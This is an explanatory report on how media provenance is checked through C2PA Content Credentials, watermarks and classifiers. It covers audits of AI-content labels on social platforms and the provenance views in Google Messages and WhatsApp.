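# Provenance checks on platforms, phones and messaging apps, and what reaches the viewer

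## How provenance is checked and how the result reaches a viewer

Media provenance is the origin and editing history of a photograph, video or sound recording, including what made it and when. Picture editors and courts have long had reasons to ask about it. Anyone with a phone now has reason to ask too, because the output of image, video and voice generators often passes for real photographs and recordings.

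Three kinds of technical check can partly establish a file's provenance. Content Credentials are signed metadata that travels inside the file and records its origin and edits. A watermark is an imperceptible signal in the pixels or sound that a matching detector can read. A forensic classifier is a model that estimates from the content alone whether it is synthetic or altered. A specialist with the original file and a few minutes can often get a useful answer from one of these checks. Most people have neither the original file nor the time. They see a picture at the point of display, the screen where a feed, chat, search result or photo gallery shows it. What they learn there depends on the provider, the company whose AI system generates the content, and the platform, the company that distributes it.

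### What a Content Credential contains

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains the open format for Content Credentials. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, lists Adobe, the BBC, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Sony as members of C2PA's steering committee. The format's basic unit is the manifest, a signed record that a camera, an editing program or an AI generator writes into the file. Version 2.3 of the specification (C2PA, 2026) divides a manifest into assertions, a claim and a claim signature.

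An assertion is one statement about the file, for instance that a particular camera took it or that a program cropped it. C2PA (2025) lists twenty standard types and requires two of them in an ordinary manifest. One lists actions such as "created", "edited" or "published", and the other holds the hash that ties the manifest to the file. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) explains that a separate field for AI use distinguishes material that a model generated entirely from material that AI enhanced, a device captured or a person edited. A signing tool can set an AI indicator for each action, so a photograph with one AI-assisted edit need not carry the same description as a wholly synthetic image.

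A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. With SHA2-256, one of three functions the specification allows, the string has 256 bits. Changing a single byte of the file changes the string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file that gives the same string. The signing tool hashes the file's bytes, except those the manifest occupies (a manifest cannot contain its own hash), and stores the result in the manifest as an assertion. C2PA calls this link between manifest and file a hard binding.

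The tool then writes the claim, which lists the assertions with a hash of each, and signs it with a private key. This one signature covers both the assertions and the file, because one of the assertions contains a hash of the file. Changing a pixel or a recorded date therefore makes a hash comparison fail.

Anyone can generate a key, though, so a valid signature shows only that the signer held a particular key. To identify the signer, the manifest includes an X.509 certificate, in which a certificate authority vouches for the key's owner. Browsers use the same kind of certificate to confirm that they have reached a bank's real website. The checking program, or validator, traces the certificate back to an authority on the C2PA Trust List.

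A validator tests the signature against the public key in the certificate, confirms that the certificate was in force at the time of signing and that its issuer had not revoked it, recomputes the hash of each assertion, and finally recomputes the hash of the file. Because certificates expire, a signing tool can add a time-stamp from a trusted authority so that an old photograph can still be checked years later. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) lists three possible results: "Valid", which means that the record and content are intact but the signer may not be on the list; "Trusted", which means that the signer is on it; and "No Content Credentials found".

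When a program that supports the format saves an edited version of a signed photograph, it writes a new manifest and keeps the old one as an "ingredient". A validator can test only the newest manifest's hash against the file, because the earlier version of the picture is no longer there. For older manifests, it relies on the validation result that the editing program recorded when it imported them.

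"Trusted" overstates what the check shows. The signer is a product, such as a camera or an image generator. IPTC explains that publishers who want their own name in the record must add a separate identity statement, with a second certificate. C2PA opened its testing programme for products in June 2025, and 54 products from 31 companies had passed by 14 May 2026. None of this shows whether a picture is true. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Public content provenance for organizations* (2025), published jointly with its British counterpart, compares the process to a notary confirming who signed and when, while readers still have to decide what to believe. A photograph of a screen, or a picture signed with a stolen key, would pass every comparison above.

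### What a missing credential means

If the validator finds nothing, either no tool signed the file or something later removed the manifest. Official advice on how to treat such files is inconsistent, even within C2PA. C2PA's explainer answers "Maybe" to the question "Should I distrust media without Content Credentials?" C2PA does not want a two-tier system in which unsigned media automatically counts for less. Its July 2026 deployment guidance, however, tells readers to treat content with missing credentials cautiously. NSA's *Content Credentials* (2025), issued with Australian, Canadian and British partners, holds that missing provenance information should not automatically lower trust, since people withhold it for privacy and other legitimate reasons. The agencies add that wide adoption may lead the public to suspect unsigned media anyway, which is roughly the outcome IPTC hopes for.

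A missing provenance credential is informative only where most authentic files still have one when they reach the viewer. As of December 2026, few cameras and phones sign what they capture, and many services discard the credential, so authentic photographs usually arrive without one. Suspicion of unsigned pictures would therefore fall mainly on people who took authentic photographs with ordinary phones.

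Ordinary handling can break a provenance record, because the hash depends on the file's bytes, not on how the image looks. When someone posts a large photograph, the platform usually makes smaller, more compressed copies for different screens. These copies look the same to a viewer, but their bytes differ, so the hash comparison fails just as it would if someone had painted out a face. Often there is no manifest left to check, because software that re-encodes a file commonly drops it along with the other metadata, a loss called stripping.

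The C2PA specification allows a platform to sign each resized copy with a new manifest that records the conversion and points back to the original. C2PA acknowledges that social media platforms commonly display copies without a manifest.

### Watermarks, scores and thresholds

A watermark avoids the problem because it is part of the picture itself, where it can survive compression and even a screenshot. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the system Google uses to mark its AI-generated images, which had by then marked more than ten billion images and video frames. An encoder alters a finished image slightly, in a way that people should not notice, and a decoder later checks a copy for the alteration. Because the encoder works after generation, it can serve any image model. The decoder is "blind", meaning it needs neither the unmarked original nor the prompt. It can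 also recover a payload, a short string of bits that might, for example, show which model generated the image.

Watermark designers have to trade invisibility, robustness and payload size against one another. A robust mark with a large payload would be easy to make if it could be visible.

The decoder computes a score for each image, and someone must choose the threshold above which the detector reports a watermark. Raising the threshold reduces the false positive rate, the share of unmarked images that the detector wrongly flags, but it also reduces the true positive rate, the share of marked images that it catches. Engineers therefore fix a low false positive rate and then compare systems by how many marked images they catch at that rate. Gowal and colleagues calibrated the systems in their comparison to a false positive rate of 0.1%, at which a detector still wrongly flags about 1,000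 of every million unmarked images. They also treat the choice of when a detector should abstain as a design decision, so a deployed check may return "uncertain" as well as yes or no.

*AngelFingerprint* (2026) tests a watermark for AI-edited images. The verifier extracts a vector from the image and compares its length with a threshold of 12. At that threshold, the detector caught every marked image, with a false positive rate of 1%. The test used 200 images per group, so 1% is two images. The researchers acknowledge that 200 images cannot establish a rate below one in 10,000, and a platform that scans billions of uploads would need a rate at least that low. They would also set a new threshold for a different image model.

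A detection shows only that a particular encoder marked the image. If the detector finds no mark, a camera may have taken the picture, another company's generator may have made it, the provider may not yet have started marking, or someone may have removed the mark. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) tested 200 images that users had made with OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 and posted on X, and found a SynthID watermark in 36. Most of the other 164 had no mark because OpenAI was still rolling the watermark out, and marked images appeared in the sample only from 25 April 2026. None of the non-AI images in the test set off the detector, so a positive result in that sample was excellent evidence that an image was AI-generated, but a negative result was very weak evidence that it was not.

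### How a durable credential recovers the record

A durable credential combines a manifest, which carries plenty of information but is easily lost, with a watermark, which carries little but survives handling. The signing tool hides an identifier in the image as a watermark, notes this in the manifest, and stores a copy of the manifest in an online repository. If a platform then strips the manifest from the file, a validator can still extract the identifier from the pixels and use it to retrieve the copy. If the image has no watermark, the validator may be able to use a fingerprint, a value computed from how the content looks or sounds, much as a music-matching service recognises a song from a short sample. Fingerprinting requires no change to the file. C2PA calls both methods soft bindings.

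The recovered record describes the original file, so the copy on the viewer's screen will still fail the hash comparison. Someone has to judge whether the copy and the original are the same picture. C2PA recommends that a person review any match made by fingerprint, because fingerprints find near matches. IPTC suggests storing a thumbnail of the original for comparison.

In practice, someone must also run the repositories, and the specification currently expects a validator to query every registered watermarking system in turn. Most watermarking systems are proprietary, because an attacker can easily reverse-engineer a published one. Adobe has published its system, TrustMark, as an open specification, so TrustMark protects against accidental stripping but offers little protection against someone who tries to remove the mark.

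### What a forensic classifier estimates

A forensic classifier needs no cooperation from whoever made the content. Its developers train a neural network on pictures labelled real or synthetic. The network outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each picture, and training adjusts its weights so that the number moves towards 1 for synthetic pictures and towards 0 for real ones. The network comes to rely on whatever differences separate the two sets, such as traces of the generator's method, patterns of noise, or sometimes an accidental difference in how the developers saved the files. For a new picture it might return 0.87, which a website may present as "87% likely AI".

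That figure doesn't account for how common synthetic pictures are where this one appeared, so it is easy to read too much into it. In an invented example, a classifier flags 90% of synthetic pictures and 5% of real ones, and one picture in twenty in a feed is synthetic. Out of 1,000 pictures, it flags 45 of the 50 synthetic ones and about 48 of the 950 real ones, so a flagged picture is slightly more likely to be real than synthetic.

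The threshold is again a choice. In the GPT-Image-2 test, one classifier separated the AI images from the others only at a very low threshold, so a threshold in the middle of the scale would have missed some of the AI images. The classifier most often attributed the images to GPT-Image-2, which suggests that its training had covered that generator. Classifiers have no such training on generators released later, which is one reason they do worse outside the laboratory.

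A classifier checks whether content resembles the synthetic examples in its training set, so a low score means only that it found no strong resemblance. Gowal and colleagues add that even a perfect detector of AI content would not establish provenance, because it would usually leave the specific origin unknown. The NSA and its partners describe detection as a cat-and-mouse game but still expect to need it, because some people will never disclose where their media came from.

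### Five steps from the check to the viewer

All of this can work and leave the viewer none the wiser. For a mark to do its job, five things have to happen in order:

1. A provider or device maker marks the content.
2. The mark survives until a program checks for it.
3. The app that displays the content reads the mark.
4. The app shows the result as a label, the visible notice that a viewer sees.
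5. The viewer notices the label and understands it.

Most engineering work has gone into the first two steps. C2PA's diagram of its trust model shows the consumer in dashed lines, as a party the model does not specify, but the workflow in C2PA's explainer does end with a "presentation" stage, in which an application puts a badge or icon on verified content. According to IPTC, as of July 2026 apps do not show Content Credentials by default, so people need a browser extension or a site such as LinkedIn that displays a "cr" pin.

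Anyone else can upload the file to a public verification page, but this takes effort, and a copy saved from a feed has often already lost its manifest. LinkedIn strips the metadata from the images it displays, so a user who sees the pin cannot confirm it by checking that image with another validator.

Reading marks at scale also costs money. Gowal and colleagues expect detectors to run far more often than encoders, eventually on most of what people share on the web, which would make detection speed the bottleneck. For the fifth step, C2PA advises publishers to put a plain-language explanation beside the icon, because most of the public will not know what it means.

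Losses at each step multiply. The shares below are invented to show the arithmetic and measure nothing. Start with 1,000 AI-generated images.

| Step | Who controls it | Invented share that passes | Images left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Marked | Provider | 90% | 900 |
| 2. Mark survives | Every app and site that handles the file | 70% | 630 |
| 3 and 4. Read and shown | Platform | 60% | 378 |
| 5. Noticed and understood | Viewer, and whoever designed the label | 30% | 113 |

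That is 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.113, or about 11%. About 89 viewers in 100 learn nothing, even though no share in the table is below 30%. The largest gain would come from every viewer noticing and understanding the labels they already get, which would raise the result to 37.8% with the other shares unchanged. If every surviving mark led to a label, the result would be 18.9%, and perfect marking by every provider would raise it to only 12.6%.

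Multiplying the shares is correct only if each is a share of the images that passed the previous step. Suppose instead that 70% of all marked images keep their marks, 60% of all marked images go to apps that read and show them, and every image in the second group is also in the first, because the apps that show labels also preserve metadata. Then 60% of marked images get a label, rather than the 42% that multiplying the two figures would give, and the final result is about 16%.

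TikTok looks for a manifest when a user uploads a file, so it can keep showing a label after its own compression has destroyed the manifest. A picture that lost its manifest in a messaging app before the upload gets no such label unless the platform also looks for a watermark.

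## AI labels on social platforms and how often they appear

In 2024, TikTok, LinkedIn, Meta and Google all said they would help users recognise AI-generated posts. Since late 2025, journalists and academics have tested this by generating images and videos, confirming that the files carry a machine-readable mark, posting them and checking whether a label appears. If none does, either the file lost its mark on the way, or the platform failed to read the mark or to show a label.

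### Posting marked files and counting the labels

The smallest of these tests is The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). In October 2025 reporters made a clip with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, and confirmed that its Content Credentials named both Sora and OpenAI. They posted it to eight platforms with the default settings. Seven showed viewers no notice. YouTube added the words "Altered or synthetic content" to the video's description, where only people who clicked through would see them, and the notice did not mention AI. All eight platforms removed the Content Credentials, so people who came across the clip could not check it for themselves. TikTok and LinkedIn broke a promise to use Content Credentials to label AI video. Meta and Pinterest had promised labels only for images.

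Later that month Indicator, a publication about digital deception, published an audit in which Alexios Mantzarlis and Nasha Dutta posted 516 AI images and videos over three weeks to Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled only the videos made with its own in-app tool. Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. This is harder to excuse than missing a competitor's content, because a company that runs both the generator and the platform can settle on a mark without anyone else's cooperation. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and described labelling as a work in progress.

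Mantzarlis repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator reported that LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube roughly half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Every platform except Instagram had improved since October.

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) is the newest test and covers more generators. In September 2026 the researchers used ten popular AI tools to make 17 files showing a realistic person walking down a street, as an image, a video or both, depending on the tool. They checked each file for marks with four freely available methods, then posted the files from an empty account to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube (which took only the videos). After 24 hours, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads (61%).

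| Platform | Indicator, March 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | not tested |
| Pinterest | 67% | not tested |
| YouTube | about half | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| TikTok | about a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| Instagram | 15 of 105 images (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
| X | not tested | 7 of 17 (41%) |

The two columns cover different mixes of generators, and a single file changes the September figures by at least 6 percentage points, so small differences between the columns mean little. Instagram's rise from 14% to 82% is too large to dismiss for these reasons.

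These testers posted only AI content. A platform that put an AI label on every upload would have scored 100%, so the results do not measure how often platforms mislabel genuine photographs as AI.

### Why one platform labels a file and another misses it

IPTC traced many of the March failures to where each generator writes its mark and where each platform looks for it. IPTC's Digital Source Type vocabulary is a standard list of terms for how a picture was made, including "trainedAlgorithmicMedia" for pictures made by a trained model. Google, Meta and OpenAI all use this vocabulary but store the term in different places. Meta AI writes it into the file's XMP header, a block of plain text in which photo software keeps information such as captions. OpenAI and Google write it inside a C2PA manifest, but they follow different versions of the C2PA specification. A platform's software finds the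 term only if it looks in the right place and can interpret the C2PA version used there.

In March LinkedIn read manifests but ignored the XMP header, so it labelled everything from Google and OpenAI and nothing from Meta. Pinterest checked both, but its software could handle only OpenAI's simpler manifests, so it labelled OpenAI's and Meta's output and missed Google's. If Mantzarlis posted about the same number of files from each company, labelling all of two companies' files and none of the third's would give a score of 67%, and this probably explains most of the result.

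At that point, Instagram seems to have read the XMP header and ignored manifests. It could recognise only Meta AI's images, and it labelled only some of them. Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee, but Indicator found that the company was not adding Content Credentials to images and videos from its own AI site.

IPTC proposes that generators write the term in both the header and the manifest, and that platforms read both. Adding the term to a header takes almost no effort, but a header is weaker evidence than a manifest because it is unsigned, so anyone with a metadata editor can insert or delete the term.

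Mantzarlis also found that the device used to upload a file affected whether it got a label, probably because phones and computers save and process files differently before the platform receives them. The Decoder, a technology news site, found that on a computer, a video saved with Sora's download button kept its Content Credentials, while the same video saved by right-clicking and choosing "Save as" had none. A platform that relies on metadata would treat the two files differently. Phone apps that compress a video before sending it could also remove the credentials, and the platform's engineers would not see the loss.

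A platform that reads a mark may still not show viewers a label. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read provenance data and sometimes use it only internally. A California law will require large platforms to make this data available to users from January 2027.

By September 2026 some of these mismatches had disappeared. Eleven of the 17 files Rijsbosch and colleagues posted had a manifest that C2PA's public checking tool could read, and Instagram labelled all eleven. TikTok, which did not recognise Meta AI's images in March, labelled the one in this test. Both companies appear to have widened what their software looks for.

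TikTok failed to label four of the eleven files with a readable manifest, including both from OpenAI, two months after it joined C2PA's steering committee. X also left four unlabelled. YouTube received five of these files and failed to label two, one of them a Sora video, although it had labelled everything from OpenAI in March. Every platform labelled the files from Gemini, Google's AI model. Kling, a Chinese generator, marks its files with a metadata field called AIGC, which C2PA's tool could not verify. Platforms labelled its two files in one of seven uploads.

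Two files, both from the generator Luma, had a visible watermark but no machine-readable mark that the researchers could find. Excluding the seven uploads of these files, the platforms labelled 34 of 52 uploads, or 65%. The other 18 carried a mark that free public tools could detect, but the platforms did not label them. YouTube labelled the Luma video and Instagram labelled the Luma image, so both platforms must sometimes use something other than metadata, either a classifier or software that recognises visible watermarks.

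The researchers then downloaded their own posts wherever the platforms allowed it. Most of the metadata was gone, but the marks that OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools detect had survived, as expected of watermarks in the pixels. TikTok was the only platform that consistently wrote its own label into the file, both in the metadata and as Content Credentials. A video downloaded from TikTok and posted elsewhere therefore has a new mark that the next platform can read, while an image downloaded from X usually has only the generator's watermark, if there is one.

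### How much of the AI content in a feed carries a label

These tests are close to a best case because the tester posts a fresh file with its marks intact. People who want to deceive will remove the marks, and many other files lose their metadata in ordinary handling.

To measure what users see, Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected 10,722 posts from the same four platforms in late August 2026, using new accounts and the platforms' default recommendations. Fifteen of their search words concerned topics of public risk, such as "war", "police" and "climate", and five concerned AI. Three of the researchers then checked a random sample of 500 posts by hand for deepfakes. European Union rules define these roughly as realistic generated or manipulated content that a viewer could wrongly take for authentic.

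Of the 400 posts found through the risk words, 43 were deepfakes, and 14 of those (33%) had a platform label. Because the sample is so small, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 48%. The deepfakes in the sample had a median of 160,000 views. Posts found through AI-related words had labels much more often, probably because people who write "madewithai" under a video are also willing to tick a disclosure box.

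The researchers counted a post as generated or manipulated only if they saw clear signs of it. Five other posts had an AI label even though the researchers found no clear signs. Some of those labels may have been mistakes, but others may have correctly marked fakes that three experienced people could not spot. If so, the sample contains other deepfakes that neither the researchers nor the platforms caught, and the share with a label is lower than 33%.

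Labelling also depends heavily on uploaders' honesty. Where the data showed who had applied the label, creators had added 42% of labels on Instagram and 37% on TikTok. These shares are lower than in 2025, when audits found that creators had supplied most labels. Rijsbosch and colleagues summarise an August 2025 study of automated TikTok accounts, in which creators had labelled 30% of the posts and TikTok had labelled 1%.

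### What TikTok's three billion labels measure

On 27 July 2026, C2PA announced that TikTok had labelled more than 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated. This is the largest labelling figure any platform gave in 2026, and it is evidence that labelling works at scale. Tubefilter (2024) had already reported TikTok's plan to read Content Credentials automatically.

The count doesn't show what share of TikTok's AI content is labelled, because C2PA's announcement doesn't give the total number of AI posts. TikTok has labelled three-quarters of its AI posts if it hosts 4 billion of them, but only a fifth if it hosts 15 billion. The count would also keep growing while the labelled share fell if the total number of AI posts grew at a faster rate.

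Independent audits allow a rough estimate of the total number of AI posts on TikTok. Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Generated Algorithmic Virality*, a report by the research group AI Forensics, found that 58% of the AI content in their first TikTok collection had no label, and 41% in their second. If those rates held across the whole platform, 3 billion labelled posts would imply a total of 5.1 to 7.1 billion AI posts, 2.1 to 4.1 billion of them unlabelled. The rates come from search results for popular hashtags in 2025, and TikTok's labelling has changed since, so these totals are only order-of-magnitude estimates.

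The figure also combines labels based on quite different evidence. C2PA attributes it to Content Credentials, invisible watermarks, labelling tools and creator education. A label counts the same whether it comes from a video generator's signed manifest or a box the uploader ticked, and the total includes genuine videos that somebody labelled by mistake.

TikTok could estimate its own coverage rate by having trained reviewers classify a random sample of uploads, as Rijsbosch and colleagues did on a small scale. The estimate would be uncertain because reviewers miss good fakes, but it would show whether coverage was rising. The disclosures required by European law do not yet provide this rate. Large platforms must log their moderation decisions in a public EU database, but the researchers found no way to filter it for labelling.

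Meta has published more detail, though the data are now two years old. Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025) covers 29 days in October 2024, when Instagram showed its "AI info" label more than 1 trillion times on over 330 million pieces of content. Users tapped the label or took some other action on it just over 60 million times, or about six times for every 100,000 appearances. On Facebook the rate was about seven. Meta counts a view whenever the app draws the label on the screen, whether or not anyone notices it, and like TikTok it gives no total for AI content. The rate is still useful for judging label designs, because it shows that information behind a tap reaches hardly anyone who sees the label.

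### What the viewer sees

The table describes the labels for images and video as of late summer 2026. The details for LinkedIn come from IPTC and from *Can We Trust AI Labels?* by DAIDAC, a centre that studies misinformation. Those for the other platforms come from Rijsbosch and colleagues.

| Platform | Wording | Position | What a tap adds | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | "CR" badge | On the image | Whether AI was used, the software or camera, the date, the issuer | Content Credentials |
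| TikTok | "Creator labeled as AI-generated" or "Contains AI-generated media" | On the post | An explanation, on phones only | Uploader's word, Content Credentials, TikTok's own tools |
| YouTube | "AI" beside an information symbol | Below the player, or over a Short; some notices only in the description | "Made with AI", sometimes with the source | Uploader's word, Content Credentials, YouTube's own tools, internal detection |
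| Instagram | "AI info", or "Likely made with AI" | "AI info" on the post; "Likely made with AI" only in the description | The meaning and source of the label | Uploader's word, metadata, Meta's own tools |
| X | "Made with AI" or "Made with Grok Imagine" | On the post | Nothing | Uploader's word; X does not disclose its detection methods |

Unlike the others, LinkedIn's "CR" badge shows that an image has verified Content Credentials, which can come from a camera or an AI generator. A viewer has to select the badge to learn which of the two made the picture. Someone who mistakes "CR" for an AI warning may doubt an authentic photograph.

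TikTok's wording is the clearest about who is making the claim. "Creator labeled as AI-generated" is the uploader's statement, and "Contains AI-generated media" is TikTok's. On X, "Made with AI" may be based on a signed manifest or the uploader's word, and viewers have nothing to tap to find out which. Of the four platforms in the September study, only X does not require uploaders to disclose AI content.

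YouTube has changed most since the Washington Post's test, when its only notice was in the description. YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* announced in May 2026 that the label for realistic AI content would move to a line directly below the player on long videos and onto the picture on Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos. Notices about cartoons or slight alterations stay in the expanded description. At the same time, YouTube began labelling videos that its systems identify as containing substantial realistic AI content when the uploader has not declared it. *YouTube labels AI-generated music* (Hutchinson, 2026) reported in October that the company had extended labels to AI-generated songs in its music service and its main app.

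On YouTube, whether an uploader can remove an AI label depends on the evidence behind it. An uploader who disagrees with the automatic detection can change the disclosure in the video's settings, but cannot remove a label based on the use of YouTube's own AI tools or on Content Credentials that describe the video as fully AI-generated. This division is sensible because a signed record is much less likely to be wrong than a classifier. However, it lets a dishonest uploader whose video has no manifest switch the label off, unless YouTube objects.

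A label's position matters because so few people look further. Among the labelled posts that Rijsbosch and colleagues collected, the label was in plain view on all of those from TikTok and X, 82% of those from YouTube and 60% of those from Instagram. The rest had a notice only in the description, one or two taps away. In the researchers' upload test, six of Instagram's 14 labels seem to have been hidden in this way, though every file was wholly AI-generated. Counting only visible labels would cut the share of test files that Instagram labelled from 82% to 47%, close to X's 41%.

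Pinterest applies its labels automatically from both kinds of metadata. It also has a setting that reduces the amount of AI content a user sees, which few large sites offer. According to AI Directory's summary of an article in The Verge, the setting was hard to find, and the writer who used it still saw many posts that looked AI-made. Such a filter can only remove content the platform has recognised as AI-made, so users still see whatever it misses.

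### How Meta's label went from "Made with AI" to "AI info"

Meta's AI label originated in a case about a video edited without AI. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted footage of President Biden with his granddaughter, looped to suggest inappropriate behaviour. Meta left it up, and the case went to the Oversight Board, the independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. The Board agreed that the clip did not break Meta's policy on manipulated media, because nobody had used AI to alter it. In February 2024 the Board recommended that Meta label misleading AI-altered media instead of removing it.

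Meta started labelling a wide range of images, video and audio "Made with AI" in May 2024. According to Instagram's help page from June of that year, uploaders had to label realistic video and audio themselves. They did not have to label images, but Instagram would label an image automatically if it detected an AI signal in the file.

The trouble came from Meta's rule for images, which applied the same "Made with AI" label to a retouched photograph as to a picture generated from a prompt. Photographers who had used an AI feature in Photoshop or Lightroom to adjust a real picture found the label on their work. The software had correctly detected that AI was involved, but the label falsely said that AI had made the picture.

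In response, Meta replaced "Made with AI" in July 2024 with "AI info", a phrase vague enough to cover both cases. In September, according to techyes, it moved the label on images and videos that users had only edited with AI from beneath the user's name to a menu in the top right corner of the post. Wholly generated content kept its label in view. PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024) quotes Meta as saying that the new arrangement would better reflect how much AI went into the content.

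This solved the photographers' problem but created another, because the extent of an edit is a poor guide to how misleading it is. A fully generated mountain landscape can deceive nobody about anything important, while changing one face or object in real news footage can reverse its meaning. The Biden clip was an alteration of real footage. If its maker had used AI for a similar edit, Meta's September 2024 design would have put the notice in a menu.

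Since then Meta has added a label for whole accounts, an optional "AI creator" tag that Instagram introduced in May 2026. Engadget's *Instagram is testing optional 'AI creator' labels* noted that Meta had not yet answered the Oversight Board's recommendations on improving its detection. EMARKETER's *Instagram's optional AI creator tags offer voluntary disclosure amid detection gaps* quotes the Board's call in March for Meta to do more about deceptive AI content. MediaPost's *Instagram Limits Reach For Creator Profiles Without 'AI-Generated' Label* reports that, as of the end of August, accounts featuring an AI-generated person must use the tag "AI-generated profile" or Instagram will stop recommending their posts.

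The photographers' complaint came back that same month. Instagram had begun putting an "AI Content" label on pictures after small edits with ordinary tools, such as the background remover in the design program Canva, while leaving images from AI generators unlabelled. gen-ai.news' *Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (2026) suggests that Meta's software may be reacting to metadata left by the editing program. Qué!'s *Etiquetas de IA en Instagram* (2026) reported the same errors in Spain. These are users' complaints, and nobody has measured how common the mistakes are, but they are the main public evidence on false labels because the upload tests posted no real photographs. They also cast some doubt on Instagram's good result in September, because Instagram may have caught more AI images partly by labelling all images more readily.

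Meta's latest change, which took effect on 2 December 2026, requires uploaders to label any AI-generated image that someone could reasonably mistake for a real photograph. Its rules had previously exempted images, and a Meta help page from the spring gave a picture of a person riding a bull as an example that needed no label. Meta still exempts minor edits, such as beauty filters, background blur and colour correction, along with cartoons and other obviously stylised work. If Instagram detects a realistic AI post without a label, it stops recommending the post to people who do not follow the account, and it can stop recommending accounts that repeatedly post such content. *Instagram to stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts without labels* (Sunnetci, 2026) reports that a creator can restore a post's reach by adding the label or by appealing successfully. Meta says the label itself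 does not reduce a post's reach.

Under the old rules, uploaders gained nothing by disclosing AI use and might have feared losing viewers. Now they face a penalty if Instagram catches them not disclosing it. Instagram and its video-editing app also show a notice before publication when a file contains signs of AI, which should help people who did not realise that a program had used AI on their file.

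The penalty depends on the same detection as the labels, though. According to Meta's policy page, cited in KBY Technologies' *Instagram AI Label Rules*, detection is based on C2PA and IPTC metadata, and Meta cannot label every AI-generated item. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*, reports that Instagram admits its systems make mistakes and expects more false positives as enforcement expands. A careless uploader who leaves the metadata in place will receive a notice and perhaps an automatic label, but someone who posts a screenshot of the same image will often escape both. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, doubts that Meta will enforce the rule effectively, given how much unlabelled AI content its platforms already host.

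## Provenance in Google Messages and WhatsApp

A social platform can read every upload, so it can look for a mark before it compresses the file. Checking provenance is harder in private chats, because the company that carries the message often cannot read it and the sender's phone may have discarded the provenance record before sending the message. Google Messages, the texting app on many Android phones, now reads signed records in the files people receive. WhatsApp, which Meta owns, is adding a label only for its public broadcasts, and the person posting applies it.

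### Google Messages' credential view

Google Messages had added a view of Content Credentials by the start of September 2026. To open it, the recipient presses and holds a message containing a photo, video or audio file, taps "Info", and scrolls down to "How this was made" (Sood, 2026, *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*). Depending on the file, the section may show that a camera or microphone captured it, or that someone edited it with AI tools or with other tools. If the record shows an edit but not the type of tool used, the app displays "may have been edited by AI tools".

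That last reading means only that the record is incomplete, though it sounds like a suspicion. Some editing programs record that they changed a picture but not whether they used AI, so a photographer who only cropped a picture in one of them could get the "may have been" wording.

The full range of descriptions is probably wider. In June, before the feature worked, Android Authority's *Google Messages may soon make it easy to tell* (2026) listed 18 drafts from the app's code, including "Media made with AI", "Parts of this media were made with AI" and "Media captured with a camera without software adjustments". Drafts do not always reach the public, but these distinguish retouched photographs from synthetic ones, which Meta's "Made with AI" label failed to do in 2024.

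Some of the code entries have names beginning with "photos", so Messages has probably borrowed the panel from Google's gallery app, Google Photos, which uses the same heading. According to the Google Photos help page, each entry in the panel names the company that signed the information, such as "Info by Google LLC", with the most recent signer first. The panel shows an error if someone changed the file without updating its record, or if the record is malformed or uses an unsupported version of the format. Google Photos supports versions 2.1 and 2.2, although C2PA has since published 2.3. It does not fetch manifests stored outside the file, so it cannot recover a durable credential after an app has stripped the metadata. Messages probably has the same limits.

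If the file has no compatible credentials, the section does not appear, and someone who has never heard of it will not notice that it is missing. Sood warns that a missing record does not make a file authentic.

The view works only in the Android app. It is not available in Google Messages for web, or to iPhone owners who receive the same picture in Apple's Messages app.

Few recipients are likely to find the panel even on Android, because nothing on the picture prompts them to look. Instagram's "AI info" label was visible, and hardly anyone tapped it. People may be more curious about a picture from a friend, but they would have to be far more curious for the panel to matter much. Android Authority had hoped in June that Google would show the result in the chat itself.

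Google could do that, but it would have to place the mark carefully. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), a report on provenance methods, points out that anyone can paste the "cr" icon onto a picture to make it appear to have Content Credentials. A mark that the app draws outside the picture would be much harder to fake, because the sender controls only the picture itself.

### WhatsApp's label for channels

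A WhatsApp channel is a one-way broadcast from an administrator to followers. In early August 2026, WABetaInfo, a site that examines test versions of WhatsApp, found an unfinished label for AI-generated media in channels. Mendes (2026), in *WhatsApp channel admins will soon get the ability to flag AI-generated media*, linked the label to the European Union's transparency rules, which took effect that month. By 31 August, some testers had the label on both Android phones and iPhones.

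According to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out AI content label for channels on Android*, a channel administrator adds the label by pressing and holding an update and choosing "Add AI content label". A small "AI content" tag then appears in the bottom left corner of the message, near the time and view count, where followers see it without tapping anything. The administrator cannot remove the label, whereas YouTube lets an uploader reverse an AI disclosure in some cases. WhatsApp's rule prevents an administrator from adding the label to satisfy a regulator and later removing it, but an administrator who labels a genuine photograph by mistake can only correct the error by deleting the update.

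WhatsApp may also detect AI content and apply the label itself, but it has not explained what the detection relies on. It could run the detection on its servers, because it does not encrypt channels the way it encrypts private chats.

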